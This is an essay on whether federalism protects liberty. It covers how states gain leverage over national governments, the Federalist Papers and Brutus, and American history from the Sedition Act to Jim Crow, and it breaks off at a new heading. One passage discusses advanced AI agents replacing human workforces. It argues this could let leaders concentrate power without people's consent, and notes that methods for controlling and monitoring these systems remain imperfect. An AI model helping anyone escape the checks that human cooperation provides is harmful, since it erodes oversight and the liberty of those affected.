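# Whether federalism protects liberty, and how advanced AI could erode it

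## What federalism is, and what gives states power over a national government

Federalism is a system in which two levels of government each hold power of their own over the same people and territory. The United States, Germany, Canada, Australia and India all have a national government and states, provinces or Länder, and citizens vote for both levels and must obey the laws of both. Defenders of federalism say it protects liberty. James Madison, for example, argued in 1788 that two levels of government guard rights better than one. Critics answer that it has often sheltered local oppressors. Assessing this dispute first requires a definition, because many countries have regional governments but only some are federations.

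The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) describes a federation as a system in which a constitution divides power by territory between member units and a common government, and neither side can change the division alone. Both levels of government act directly on citizens, who elect both. A confederation is looser, with a common body that typically binds the member governments rather than their citizens and often has no taxes of its own. On many issues, any member can veto its decisions. The American states formed a confederation from 1776 to 1787. A unitary country is the most centralized of the three. It may give its regions budgets and elected assemblies, but the national legislature can usually take these back at any time.

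France did something close to that in 2015. An ordinary statute, the French Parliament's *LOI no 2015-29 du 16 janvier 2015* (2015), merged many of the country's regions with their neighbors, cutting the number on the mainland from 22 to 13. The regions had no veto. Alsace, Champagne-Ardenne and Lorraine became a single region, and the statute made Strasbourg its capital. Elsewhere the government set a provisional capital by decree after asking the regional councils, and it could treat a council that gave no opinion within three months as having agreed. The Council of Europe's *The Congress debated the situation of local and regional democracy in France* (2016) reports many complaints about a lack of consultation, and a finding that France had breached the European Charter of Local Self-Government. A French minister replied that the government had consulted every association of elected representatives.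 According to a parliamentary answer from the Assemblée nationale, France's Constitutional Council had already rejected the complaint.

Britain's devolved governments have more power than French regions, but their power is no more secure. The official notes to *Section 28* of the Scotland Act 1998 confirm that the UK Parliament at Westminster can still make any law for Scotland. They also describe the Sewel Convention, a political understanding that Westminster will not normally legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. In Northern Ireland, the UK government has taken back devolved powers several times. Queen Mary University of London's *Assuming full and direct responsibility* recounts that in March 1972 Prime Minister Edward Heath told the House of Commons that the UK government would take over the province's administration, and asked Parliament to transfer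 all the powers of the Northern Ireland Parliament and Government. Devolution returned in 1999. London then suspended it in February 2000, twice for a day in 2001, and from 2002 to 2007, according to the Institute for Government's *Direct rule in Northern Ireland*.

Germany's federal government may compel a state (Land) such as Bavaria to comply if it fails in its legal duties, but only with the consent of the Bundesrat, according to Article 37 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution (English text on Legislationline). The Bundesrat is the chamber in which the state governments sit, so they vote on whether the federal government may coerce one of them.

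### Three meanings of liberty

Much of the disagreement over federalism and liberty is between people who mean different things by "liberty". Some mean freedom from a national tyrant, where nobody in the capital can seize the whole country because other governments hold part of the power. Some mean individual rights against any government, whether national, state or local. Others mean a local majority's freedom to rule itself, as French speakers in Quebec want to do in matters of language.

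Protecting people from their state government can conflict with protecting them from the national government, and the usual arguments for federalism obscure this conflict by assuming which government is more likely to abuse its power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the case for letting a national government protect minorities from their own state assumes that the national government is less likely to abuse them. The case for strong states as a shield against the national government needs the opposite assumption, at least for the abuses the states are meant to prevent. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1991 that the main benefit of federalism is "a check on abuses of government", a line quoted in the law review article *Agonistic Federalism*, but it did not specify which government would check the other.

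Section 1983 is a national statute that lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Suppose a county's voters elect a sheriff who promised to break up the meetings of an unpopular sect, and the sheriff does so. A member of the sect sues under Section 1983 and wins in a national court. The ruling protects individual rights, but the county's majority loses some of its freedom to govern itself to national judges. Someone who mainly fears a national tyrant therefore has some reason to be uneasy.

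In *Five Views of Federalism*, the Yale law professor Akhil Amar (1994) describes Section 1983, which lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights, as an outstanding example of national power serving liberty. He then asks who will protect people from the national government, and proposes that states pass laws letting citizens sue national officials for violating the Constitution. State law had already protected individual rights in this way. Before a Supreme Court decision of 1971, a person whose house national officers had searched unlawfully had no clear claim under national law, but could often recover damages under a state's law of trespass.

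States do not always protect liberty. A popular defense of federalism, which goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis in 1932, treats the states as laboratories that can try out policies without risk to the rest of the country. Its admirers cite Wyoming, which in 1890 was the only state where women could vote, some thirty years before the nation followed. But states can also try bad policies, and Amar objects that the laboratory view largely leaves out people who need protection from a local and perhaps temporary majority. *American Federalism*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research institute in Virginia, calls support for liberty "a possible but not a necessary feature" of federalism. That seems right, and it means that nobody can test whether federalism protects liberty without first saying whose liberty, and against whom. When a state successfully defies a president, that is evidence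 about protection from national tyranny, but it may not show how the state treats its own residents.

### What a state can withhold

The legal line between federations and unitary countries matters less in practice than the definitions suggest. After Northern Ireland's executive collapsed in January 2017, the UK government could have imposed direct rule through a new law, but chose to leave civil servants running the departments without ministers. Meanwhile, federations centralize without constitutional amendments, often because a national court reads the national government's powers broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tendency for federations to drift toward either breakup or a unitary state. A constitution gives a state a claim to its powers, but the state's ability to enforce that claim depends largely on its leverage, meaning whatever it can withhold that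 the national government needs and cannot easily replace.

Legal authority is the most obvious source of state power. A state can pass laws, prosecute crimes, license businesses and open its courts to people wronged by national officials. Where the constitution protects these powers, the national government cannot simply repeal them, but it can still obstruct their use. After federal immigration agents shot and killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minnesota, federal agencies blocked state and local investigations of the killings, according to *Agonistic Federalism*.

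States also gain power from employing the officials who carry out national programs. Germany depends on such officials to an unusual degree. The Länder execute most federal laws, as a rule in their own right, according to the Forum of Federations, an international network on federal government. *Public service Staff by type of employment contract* (2025), from the federal statistical office, Destatis, gives preliminary figures for June 2024. About 526,000 people worked at the federal level, 168,000 of them soldiers, compared with 2.66 million for the Länder and 1.8 million for the municipalities. That is roughly twelve Land and municipal employees for each federal civilian. The ratio overstates the federal government's dependence, since many of those employees are teachers, police officers and others who do the Länder's own work. Even so, a federal government that wanted to administer its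 own laws everywhere would have to set up many of the necessary offices and hire their staff from scratch.

Armed force gives states leverage in some federations and hardly any in others. American governors command the National Guard, a largely part-time military force, until the president takes it over. In 2025 President Trump mobilized 2,000 Guard troops and then 700 Marines for Los Angeles, while California's governor and the city's mayor condemned the move. German Länder have police but no soldiers, though they have some say over federal forces. When the federal government sends federal police or the army to help in a disaster that affects more than one Land, it must withdraw them as soon as the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder, demands it.

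The Bundesrat is also the clearest case of leverage through seats in national institutions. Each Land government appoints its own members, can recall them, and casts its three to six votes as a block. The Länder take part in national legislation through the chamber, and can impeach the federal president before the Constitutional Court by a two-thirds vote. The drawback is that smaller Länder have more votes per resident. North Rhine-Westphalia, with some 18 million people, has six votes, and Bremen, with about 700,000, has three. People who value majority rule across the whole nation will see this as a loss of liberty, while those who value local self-rule will see it as the chamber's purpose.

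Finally, states control land, money and records. They issue permits for roads, power lines and large buildings. In the United States they keep the voter rolls, the driver's license files and the case files of people who receive food aid. Money was once the strongest of these sources of power, because a confederation's central body may depend on what its members choose to send. Modern national governments collect their own taxes, and much of the money now flows from them to the states.

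### What refusal costs

How much leverage any of these things gives a state depends on the national government's alternatives. Suppose a state refuses to run a national program. The national government can let the program lapse there, send its own staff, or force the state to comply. It will presumably pick the cheapest option, and the cost of that option is the most that the refusal can be worth to the state in a bargain. Suppose, for illustration, that a lapse would cost the national government $3 billion, coercion would cost $2 billion in lawsuits and lost support, and sending staff would cost $1 billion. The state then has $1 billion of leverage. If a cheap substitute for those staff cuts the cost to $50 million, the state's leverage falls to $50 million without any change to the constitution.

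A national government that can find staff for one defiant state may be unable to find enough for thirty, so states that refuse together can have far more leverage than the sum of what each would have alone.

A state's power over the national government also depends on how much the state needs what that government can withhold. *Agonistic Federalism* gives two American cases from 2025. After Maine allowed two transgender children to take part in a sporting event, the Department of Agriculture cut off money for programs that feed poor children in the state, and the administration demanded an apology from the governor before it would restore the funds. In the other case, which involved no threat, staff cuts at the National Weather Service left some offices unable to keep up round-the-clock coverage when tornadoes struck Kentucky that May. States had come to rely on national forecasts and had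 no replacement ready. Even a state that is hard to replace may give way if it needs the national government more than the national government needs it.

Advanced AI matters here because it could change how much staff cost. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. The models can work as agents, which means that a person sets a goal and the system plans the steps and uses software to carry them out. Agents can often work on their own through programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they also work in large teams. Open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, are some months behind. Methods for controlling and monitoring these systems remain imperfect. Success in programming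 does not show how well agents would do the work of a state office, because a computer can test much of what a program does, but no such test exists for whether a decision on a disability claim is fair.

The political worry is that AI could let leaders act without the consent of the people whose work they now depend on. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that large undertakings have always needed large human workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Leaders had to persuade such people that the work was good, or at least acceptable, and a leader with an AI workforce would not. The essay also lists reasons why power might stay spread out: competition could keep strong models in many hands, and AI could make government more transparent and direct democracy easier. The essay is about small groups in general,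 not federations, but both sides of its argument apply to states, because a national government has had to obtain the consent of the large human workforces in state agencies, and states can buy AI too.

The next question is whether federalism protected liberty in any of the three senses. If it did, at least partly, we also need to know whether that protection survives when the national government needs fewer people.

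## 1787–1788: Madison's argument that two levels of government protect rights better than one

In the summer of 1787 a convention in Philadelphia drafted a constitution to replace the American confederation. Unlike the old Congress, the new national government could tax people directly and raise an army, and many Americans feared that it would take over the states' powers and threaten their own liberty. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay replied in the Federalist Papers, 85 essays written for New York readers under the name "Publius". The essays contain the classic argument that federalism protects liberty. They are also campaign writing by men who wanted a stronger national government and had to persuade voters that it would be safe.

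### The double security

The central passage is in *The Federalist 51* (1788), which Hamilton also claimed to have written, though the text points to Madison. Madison argues that elections are the main control on a government, but that experience has shown the need for others. The people who run each branch must have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. He writes that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and proposes tying officeholders' interests to the powers of their offices, so that a senator who wants influence has a reason to defend the Senate.

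In a country with a single government, the division into legislature, executive and courts is the only safeguard of this kind. Americans would have another, because they would first divide the power they gave up between the state and national governments, and then divide each government's share among its branches. Madison calls the result a "double security" because the two governments will control each other and each will also control itself. Someone who captured the presidency, Congress and the national courts would still face the thirteen state governments.

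Madison makes this part of the argument in only a few sentences. He discusses specific tools for controlling the branches of the national government, such as a two-chamber legislature and a limited executive veto, but he names none that a state like Virginia could use to control Congress. The argument depends on other essays in the series to supply one.

Hamilton makes the argument most directly in *The Federalist 28* (1787). He argues that if either the national government or a state invades the people's rights, they can turn to the other for help, and the side they support will win. States also make resistance easier to organize. When rulers seize power in a country with only one government, its districts have no governments to plan a defense, and citizens take up arms in confusion. A state legislature already has officials, money and public trust. It can detect a threat earlier than scattered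 citizens can, and combine its forces with those of other states. A national army that defeated one state would have to leave to fight the next, and resistance would revive behind it.

Hamilton has a good argument that states can organize resistance to national tyranny when their leaders and people want to resist, but hardly any argument that they always will. He therefore claims too much when he concludes that the states will give "complete security" against such tyranny in every possible contingency.

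### Why people would side with their states

Hamilton's *The Federalist 17* (1787) gives part of the answer. He argues that affection weakens with distance, so just as people care more for their family than their neighborhood, they will care more for their state than for the Union, unless the national government turns out to be much better run. The states would also run the ordinary criminal and civil courts, which people see protecting their lives and property, and he thought nothing did more to win a government obedience and affection. In medieval Europe, he noted, barons usually prevailed over kings. Kings who won did so chiefly because the barons had oppressed their dependents, who then sided with the crown. By this reasoning, a state that mistreats its residents loses the support it would need against the national government.

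In *Federalist 45* (1788), Madison compared the numbers of federal and state officials. Any district with one federal tax collector would have at least thirty or forty state officers, many of them people of local standing. He expected the national government to rely mostly on taxes collected at the ports, and to use state officers to collect any inland taxes. State legislatures would also elect senators, as they did until 1913, which would give senators a reason to please them. National powers would be "few and defined" and would mostly concern war, diplomacy and foreign trade. Madison admitted that war would enlarge the national government's role, but he assumed that the country would be at war only a small share of the time.

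Three days later, in *The Federalist 46* (1788), he explained how the states could use these advantages without fighting. If a state passes a law that Congress dislikes, the state's own officers carry it out at once, and Congress can hardly stop them without drastic measures. If Congress passes a law that a state dislikes, residents can refuse to cooperate with federal officers, the governor can show disapproval, and the legislature can create legal obstacles. Madison thought that a large state could cause serious trouble, and that several neighboring states acting together could obstruct the national government in ways it would hardly want to face. This leverage gives the states a way to check the national government, which the "double security" passage does not describe.

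### The army and the militia

Madison considers war between the federal government and the states only as a last resort, and he finds the idea absurd. Voters would have to keep electing traitors while the states looked on and kept supplying the growing army. Even if this happened, he argues, the army could have no more than 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. He bases this limit on the best estimate he knew, that no country could maintain a standing army larger than one hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. The army would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, serving part-time under local officers.

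500,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 17

500,000 ÷ 25,000 = 20

The militia would therefore outnumber the army by about 17 or 20 to 1. Both forces are shares of the same population, so the ratio stays the same as the country grows. Hamilton similarly argues that a country rich enough for a bigger army will also have more people to resist it. Madison's figures are rough but consistent. His fractions imply 625,000 to 750,000 people able to bear arms, so he was counting on two thirds to four fifths of them to turn out.

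Madison's calculation assumes that the larger force would win. If one trained soldier were worth twenty militiamen, the militia's advantage would disappear. Madison cites the recent victory over Britain, but the University of Louisville's *On Standing Armies and Militias* says that the militias, although brave, were no match for British professionals and could not have won independence alone. It also says Publius concedes that only a professional army can defeat a professional army. Madison's case is stronger if the militia only has to make the country ungovernable, which is close to what Hamilton describes.

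The outcome also depends heavily on which side the militia takes. If it split evenly, with 250,000 men on each side, the army would make the national side larger, at 275,000 to 280,000 men. If one state with a tenth of the militia resisted alone, its 50,000 men would outnumber the army by at most two to one. Madison avoids both cases by assuming that an attack on the states' authority would alarm all of them and unite them as British rule had.

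The states would appoint the militia's officers, which gave Madison some reason to expect its loyalty to the states. But the Constitution also let Congress organize and arm the militia and call it into national service. Madison had favored national control. He wrote in his April 1787 *Letter from James Madison to George Washington* that the militia ought "certainly" to come in some form under the authority responsible for the general defense. Command of the National Guard, the militia's modern successor, is still divided between the states and the national government.

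Finally, Madison assumes that force is made up of people, who can refuse orders. His argument depends on militiamen refusing to fight their neighbors, though not on regular soldiers disobeying, since he grants for the sake of argument that they are wholly devoted to the national government. It also depends on the limit of one soldier per hundred people, which presumably exists because every soldier leaves other work and someone else has to feed him. A government that could obtain the same force with fewer people would escape that limit, and we could then infer little about who would win from the ratio of 17 or 20 to 1.

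### Brutus's reply

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, had a formidable writer in New York who signed himself "Brutus". He did not expect soldiers to refuse orders. *Brutus 8* (1788) quotes the British politician William Pulteney, who told the House of Commons that military punishment was too swift and severe for any officer or soldier to dispute an order. Even an officer told to drag his own father out of the chamber would have to obey. *Brutus 10* (1788) adds that an army may turn on the government that raised it, as Caesar's and Cromwell's had. Brutus thought America had come close to this at the end of the Revolutionary War, when an anonymous writer urged army officers to keep their weapons until they got justice. He credited much of the peaceful outcome to the character of their commander, George Washington. Because he did not want to depend on such luck again, he proposed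 banning peacetime troops except to guard arsenals, hold frontier posts or prepare for a threatened invasion. Raising even these troops would require a two-thirds vote in Congress.

Brutus's main argument is that the national government could absorb the states without a battle. *Brutus I* (1787) calls taxation the most important power a government can have, because it eventually brings almost all the others with it. The Constitution barred states from issuing paper money, and from taxing imports or exports without the consent of Congress. That left them with direct taxes, which Congress could levy too. *Brutus 6* (1787) argues that if people could not pay both, Congress could suspend the state's tax, because it may pass any law "necessary and proper" for collecting its own. The states could then raise money only with the permission of Congress, and would not last long if they could not pay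 their officials.

Brutus expected the national courts to weaken the states too. Their judges would be independent of voters and Congress, and nobody could overrule the Supreme Court on what the Constitution meant. Each time the Court read national power broadly, the states would lose some of theirs, in what *Brutus XI* (1788) calls a "silent and imperceptible manner". In *Brutus I*, he also expected lower national courts to eclipse the state courts, which would deprive the states of what Hamilton considered their best source of popular loyalty. Congress would have a motive to allow all this, because whatever power the states kept would be a "clog upon the wheels" of national government.

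This is a good answer to Madison, whose defense depends on the states becoming alarmed. A march on Richmond would alarm every state, but a long series of tax laws and court rulings, each with its own supporters, might never do so. Hamilton thought that state legislatures would see through such pretexts. They might, but they would also need a way to stop the change. Brutus argued that the states had no lawful way to block a national law that the Constitution allowed, and could only stir up the people to resist it. Such resistance sometimes corrects abuses, he wrote, but more often destroys government. He seems to have underrated the lawful refusals that Madison had in mind, such as state officials declining to help carry out the law.

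Brutus, like Hamilton, believed that people trust distant rulers less. Hamilton concluded that the states would be safe, but Brutus concluded that citizens would not help enforce national laws, so the national government would have to enforce them with soldiers. Madison and Brutus also agreed that the need for popular support restrains a national government. Madison argued that either the national government will depend on the people, who will restrain it, or it will lack their confidence, and the states will defeat it with the people's support. Brutus thought that fear of resistance would restrain Congress only "for some time", because within a few years it would have enough revenue and force to stop worrying about resistance. He and Madison disagreed largely about whether a national government with enough money could do without people's help.

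### Small republics and the veto Madison lost

Brutus trusted the states partly because he thought that only small republics could stay free. He cited Montesquieu, who held that citizens of a small republic see the public interest more clearly and that abuses there spread less widely. Madison believed nearly the opposite. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), he defines a faction as a group, whether a minority or a majority, united by some passion or interest against the rights of others or the good of the whole community. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction can use the government to oppress everyone else. A small society contains fewer interests, so one of them is more likely to form a majority, and its members can more easily find each other and act together. A large republic contains so many interests that an oppressive majority is less likely to form. Madison argues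 that a religious sect or a craze for paper money might therefore take over a single state but is unlikely to take over the whole Union.

Madison thought the state governments, which are supposed to help protect people's rights, were more likely than the federal government to violate them. Both ideas appear in *The Federalist 51*. Soon after the "double security" passage, Madison writes that if Rhode Island were left to itself, its majorities would oppress people so often that those same majorities would soon call for a ruler independent of the voters.

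Madison avoids outright contradiction by separating two dangers. Rulers may oppress society, and other governments can then resist them. One part of society may also oppress another, and his remedy for that is a large republic with many interests. But the size of the Union protects a minority in Rhode Island only if the national government can overrule Rhode Island. Madison knew this, and before the convention he wrote to Washington proposing a national veto over state laws "in all cases whatsoever", like the one the British king had held over the colonies. Congress would act as a neutral umpire in disputes between a state's majority and its minorities. According to Madison's *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, Charles Pinckney of South Carolina moved on June 8, 1787 to let the national legislature veto any state law it judged improper. The notes should be read with some caution,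 because the historian Mary Bilder, whose view Hazzard reports in *8 June*, believes Madison later replaced the sheet containing his own remarks that day. However, his letters from the time make his position clear.

The convention rejected the proposed national veto on state laws by a bare majority, according to *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter dated October 24, 1787. Delegates expected national courts to strike down state laws that conflicted with the Constitution or national law, according to an editor's note in Teaching American History's *Debate on National Veto of State Laws*. Madison told Jefferson he thought courts were a poor substitute because it is easier to prevent a bad law than to undo it, and the people it hurts may be unable to afford an appeal against a state. He added that a state willing to defy the Union's laws might also defy its judges, and the Union would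 then have to use force. He also wrote that injustice in state laws had been "so frequent and so flagrant" that it alarmed even firm supporters of republican government.

In the same letter he judged that the states were much more likely to encroach on the national government than the reverse. Three months later, in *The Federalist 46*, he used almost the same forecast to reassure New Yorkers. He seems to have believed all along that the states would be strong, so calling this dishonest would be too simple. But the essay doesn't give his whole opinion of the states, because it presents their strength as a safeguard and omits his private worry about it.

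Without the veto, minorities within a state had to rely mainly on Hamilton's remedy of turning to the other government. But Hamilton was writing about "the people", who can decide which government prevails because there are so many of them. A minority has less influence, and enslaved people had no vote at all. Minorities needed the national majority to care about them, and it often did not under Jim Crow, the later Southern system of racial segregation.

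### What the argument predicts

If Madison and Hamilton were right, national abuses of power should alarm most states, including those whose leaders belong to the president's party. Resistance only from the president's opponents would be weaker evidence for their view, and would leave the country closer to the even split in which the national side has the larger force. We should also expect states to win mostly by refusing to help, and to win more often where the national government has few officers of its own. States should do worse during wars, and wherever people come to trust the national government more than their state.

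Brutus predicted that the states would lose their independence gradually, through taxes and court rulings, with no single step large enough to unite them. He expected the states to keep whatever role the national government needed for its own organization, so their survival alone would not refute him. The better test is whether they can still raise their own money and refuse national demands.

*The Federalist 10* predicts that state majorities will violate minority rights more often than national majorities do. If so, the states' power to resist the national government will sometimes protect the violators, since states can refuse to cooperate with national efforts to protect minorities as well as with national tyranny.

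## 1798–1965: American states as defenders and violators of rights

Madison's argument had its first serious test ten years after he published it. In July 1798, with war against France looming, the Federalist majority in Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false statements intended to defame the national government. Ragsdale (2005), in *The Sedition Act Trials*, counts at least 26 people whom the government prosecuted, all political opponents of President John Adams. One was a New Jersey man who had jeered Adams while drunk. Another was Matthew Lyon, a congressman from Vermont, who got four months in jail and a $1,000 fine, partly for a letter complaining of "ridiculous pomp" in the Adams administration. According to The New York Review of Books, Wendell Bird's *Criminal Dissent* counts 126 defendants, though that figure seems to include prosecutions that officials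 only planned.

The division of the national government into branches, half of Madison's double security, did almost nothing to protect these defendants. Federalists held Congress and the presidency, and the judges who tried the cases, including several Supreme Court justices, pressed juries to convict. The act allowed truth as a defense, but most of the statements were opinions that nobody could prove, such as that Adams was pompous.

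Thomas Jefferson, then vice president, and Madison therefore turned to the states. They drafted resolutions for the legislatures of Kentucky and Virginia, and hid their authorship because they feared arrest for sedition, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions of 1798*. Virginia's text, reproduced in the Jack Miller Center's *Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions*, declares the act unconstitutional and holds that states are "in duty bound, to interpose" when the national government dangerously exceeds its powers. Jefferson's draft for Kentucky claimed that a state could nullify a federal law that exceeded those powers within its borders. Kentucky's legislature omitted this claim in 1798 and restored it in 1799, but the 1799 text also promised that Kentucky would "bow to the laws of the Union", according to the excerpt in the University of Wisconsin's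 *The Kentucky Resolutions, 1799*.

Neither Virginia nor Kentucky did much beyond protesting. In June 1800 a federal court tried the pamphleteer James Callender in Richmond, Virginia's capital, even though the state had declared its duty to interpose. Virginia's attorney general volunteered for the defense, but the defense lawyers walked out in frustration at the judge, who sentenced Callender to nine months in jail.

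Madison had predicted that an attack on liberty would alarm all the states, but their responses varied. Tennessee's legislature called for repeal and Georgia's hoped for it, while in North Carolina and Pennsylvania the two chambers disagreed with each other. Several legislatures, mostly under Federalist control, rejected the resolutions. Massachusetts lawmakers called the act "expedient and necessary" and said that only the national courts could judge whether it was constitutional. Their reply, printed in Teaching American History's *Response to the Virginia Resolutions*, also contains a good objection to the double security. They warned that if two hostile governments fight over the same people, the people may get protection from neither and eventually submit to "some bold leader" who takes over from both.

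Voters ended the episode. Vermonters reelected Lyon while he was in jail, Jefferson won the presidency in 1800, and the act expired in March 1801. Jefferson then pardoned the people convicted under it, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Sedition Act Of 1798 Expires*. The resolutions probably helped a little by giving the opposition a platform and helping it organize as a party while its editors risked jail. But they protected free speech only from the national government. The Jack Miller Center points out that neither Madison nor Jefferson denied that a state could punish speech. As president, Jefferson suggested prosecuting, in state courts, a few of the newspapers that attacked him.

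People with very different aims later cited the resolutions too. South Carolina's defenders cited them around 1830 to claim a right to nullify a national tariff, and opponents of school desegregation cited them in the 1950s. Madison rejected South Carolina's use of them, saying that the resolutions were meant to rally opinion and that no single state could cancel a national law.

### Northern states and fugitive slaves

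Northern states resisted the return of people who had escaped from slavery. The Constitution required that they be "delivered up" to their owners, and a national law of 1793 let a slaveholder seize a person and ask a national or state judge for permission to remove them. There were few national judges, so slaveholders relied heavily on state magistrates, constables and jails. Northern states responded with personal liberty laws, which punished kidnapping and set conditions on removal. Under Pennsylvania's law of 1820, kidnappers faced up to 21 years of hard labor, and lower magistrates could no longer authorize removals. The historian H. Robert Baker judges in *Personal Liberty Laws* that this made recovering a fugitive virtually impossible. Under pressure from Maryland, Pennsylvania adopted a milder law in 1826.

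The conflict reached the Supreme Court through the case of Margaret Morgan. Her parents had been enslaved in Maryland, but she had lived as a free woman, and in 1832 she moved to Pennsylvania with her free husband. Five years later a slave catcher named Edward Prigg seized her and her children, at least one of whom had been born in Pennsylvania. A magistrate refused to handle the case, but Prigg took them to Maryland anyway. Pennsylvania convicted him of kidnapping.

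In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and struck down the state's law. Justice Joseph Story held that only Congress could regulate the return of fugitives. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Prigg v. Pennsylvania (1842)* (2006) stresses that he also held that a slave catcher needed no court's permission for a peaceful seizure. But Story reasoned that if the duty belonged to the national government, the states "cannot, therefore, be compelled" to carry it out. State magistrates could help if they wished, unless their own state forbade it, according to the text in the University of Wisconsin's *Prigg v. Pennsylvania, SCOTUS, 1842*. The opinion therefore stopped Pennsylvania from protecting Morgan but allowed every northern state to withdraw its officers from slave catching. Modern judges have expanded this idea into the anticommandeering rule,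 which bars the national government from ordering states to carry out its programs.

Massachusetts used the opening about a year later. In October 1842, a slaveholder had caught George Latimer in Boston and kept him in the city jail until public pressure made the sheriff give up custody of him. Without the jail, and facing a hostile city, the slaveholder agreed to sell Latimer to abolitionists. The state then passed *An Act Further to Protect Personal Liberty (1843)*, reproduced by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, which barred state judges from hearing claims under the 1793 law and state officers from arresting or jailing anyone as a fugitive slave. An officer who disobeyed risked a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in jail. Pennsylvania and Rhode Island passed similar laws. These laws closely resembled the obstruction that Madison had described in *The Federalist 46*.

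### The commissioners of 1850

Congress responded by replacing the officials it had lost. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, reproduced in Ohio State University's *Fugitive Slave Act (1851)*, required national courts to appoint more commissioners, who could issue warrants, hold hearings and authorize removal. Each commissioner could appoint as many people as he needed to make arrests, and these appointees could order bystanders to help. The accused person could not testify. The claimant paid the commissioner $10 if he approved the removal and $5 if he refused it, and the act's defenders attributed the difference to extra paperwork. A national marshal owed the claimant $1,000 if he refused to carry out a warrant, and the prisoner's full value as a slave if the prisoner escaped from his custody.

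The arrangement blocked most of the ways a reluctant official could protect a fugitive, and slaveholders usually won once a case came to a hearing. In *The Slave Catchers* (1970), the historian Stanley Campbell counted 191 people whom slaveholders claimed before national tribunals from 1850 to 1860. Commissioners and judges ruled on 168 of them, sending 157 (93 percent) into slavery and releasing 11. Crowds rescued another 22, and one escaped.

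But few cases got that far. The census recorded about 1,000 escapes in 1850 and 800 in 1860, which suggests some 9,000 over the decade, so the 191 claims were roughly 2 percent of them. Many of the people who escaped never reached the North, and others went on to Canada, so state refusal can explain only part of the gap. Congress had found substitutes for state officers, but without public cooperation in northern towns, enforcement was expensive. When slave catchers seized Anthony Burns in Boston in 1854, the government needed soldiers and sailors to get him out of the city. A commonly cited estimate puts the cost at $40,000, though Burns's owner had been willing to sell him for $1,200.

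That same year Congress opened Kansas and Nebraska to slavery, which angered many northerners who had tolerated the 1850 act. Several states went beyond refusing to help enforce it. Massachusetts promised a jury trial to anyone seized as a fugitive and required at least two witnesses with no financial interest in the claim. Anyone who seized a person later found to be free could get five years in prison. In Wisconsin, a crowd broke Joshua Glover out of a Milwaukee jail, and federal officers arrested a newspaper editor, Sherman Booth, for helping. The state's supreme court freed Booth twice, the second time after a federal court convicted him, according to a case summary from Princeton University.

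The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1859 that state courts had no power to free prisoners in national custody, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Ableman v. Booth* explains. Wisconsin's legislature declared the ruling void, in words borrowed from the Kentucky Resolutions. Together, *Prigg* and *Ableman* mean that a state may forbid its own officers to help enforce national law but may not stop national officers from enforcing it. This distinction still governs most disputes of this kind.

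The personal liberty laws are good evidence for Madison and Hamilton, because state governments used them to defend individuals against an unjust national law, mainly by withholding help. But these states did not consistently protect Black people. Ohio, which closed its jails to slave catchers in 1857, had passed "Black Laws" in 1804 that made Black newcomers register and post a bond. Southern politicians were also inconsistent about states' rights. When South Carolina seceded in December 1860, its convention complained that fourteen states had failed to enforce a national law.

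### What states did to their own residents

Slavery rested on state law, and by 1860 the slave states held nearly four million people in bondage. Hamilton's advice to turn to one government when the other violated their rights was useless to enslaved people, since the national government was paying to return those who fled. Only a war and the Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, ended slavery.

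Southern legislatures then passed the Black Codes to keep control of Black labor. Mississippi's code, passed in late 1865, required every Black resident to have written proof of a home or job each January. Workers who left before their contracts ended lost all the wages they had earned that year, and a sheriff could hire out anyone who could not pay a vagrancy fine. Congress responded with a civil rights act in 1866 and then put ten southern states under military rule. Army officers supervised the voter registration of roughly 700,000 Black men, and the Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, prohibited states from denying the vote because of race. Section 1983, the basis for suits against state officials, comes from an 1871 law against the Ku Klux Klan.

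This protection lasted only as long as the national majority supported it. After 1877 presidents stopped using troops to protect Black voters, and from 1890 southern states rewrote their constitutions to keep Black citizens from voting. The Fifteenth Amendment prohibited explicit racial tests, so the drafters wrote rules that did not mention race and let local officials apply them. In Mississippi a voter had to pay a poll tax and either read a section of the state constitution or explain it after hearing it read aloud. The registrar decided whether the explanation was good enough. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 required literacy or property, but exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote at the start of 1867, when almost no Black men in the state could.

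The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, according to C. Vann Woodward's *The Strange Career of Jim Crow* (1955). Without votes, Black southerners could do little to stop the laws that segregated schools, trains and hospitals, or to remove sheriffs who did not stop lynch mobs.

National institutions mostly let states keep Black citizens from voting. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for national supervision of elections, but the Senate never passed it. In 1903 Jackson Giles, a Black man from Alabama, asked the Supreme Court to order officials to register him and thousands of others. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that a court order would be worthless if the state's white population really was conspiring to keep Black people from voting, and that Giles must seek relief from the state's people or from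 the political branches in Washington. The Alabamians who might have voted to help him were barred from voting.

Disfranchisement also strengthened the states that practiced it. Their House seats were still based on their whole population, including the people they kept from voting, and their senators used long speeches to block national laws against lynching. These states then used their power in Congress to protect their control over elections. Largely because of this record, the political scientist William Riker concluded in 1964 that American federalism had mainly served white racists.

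### How Jim Crow ended

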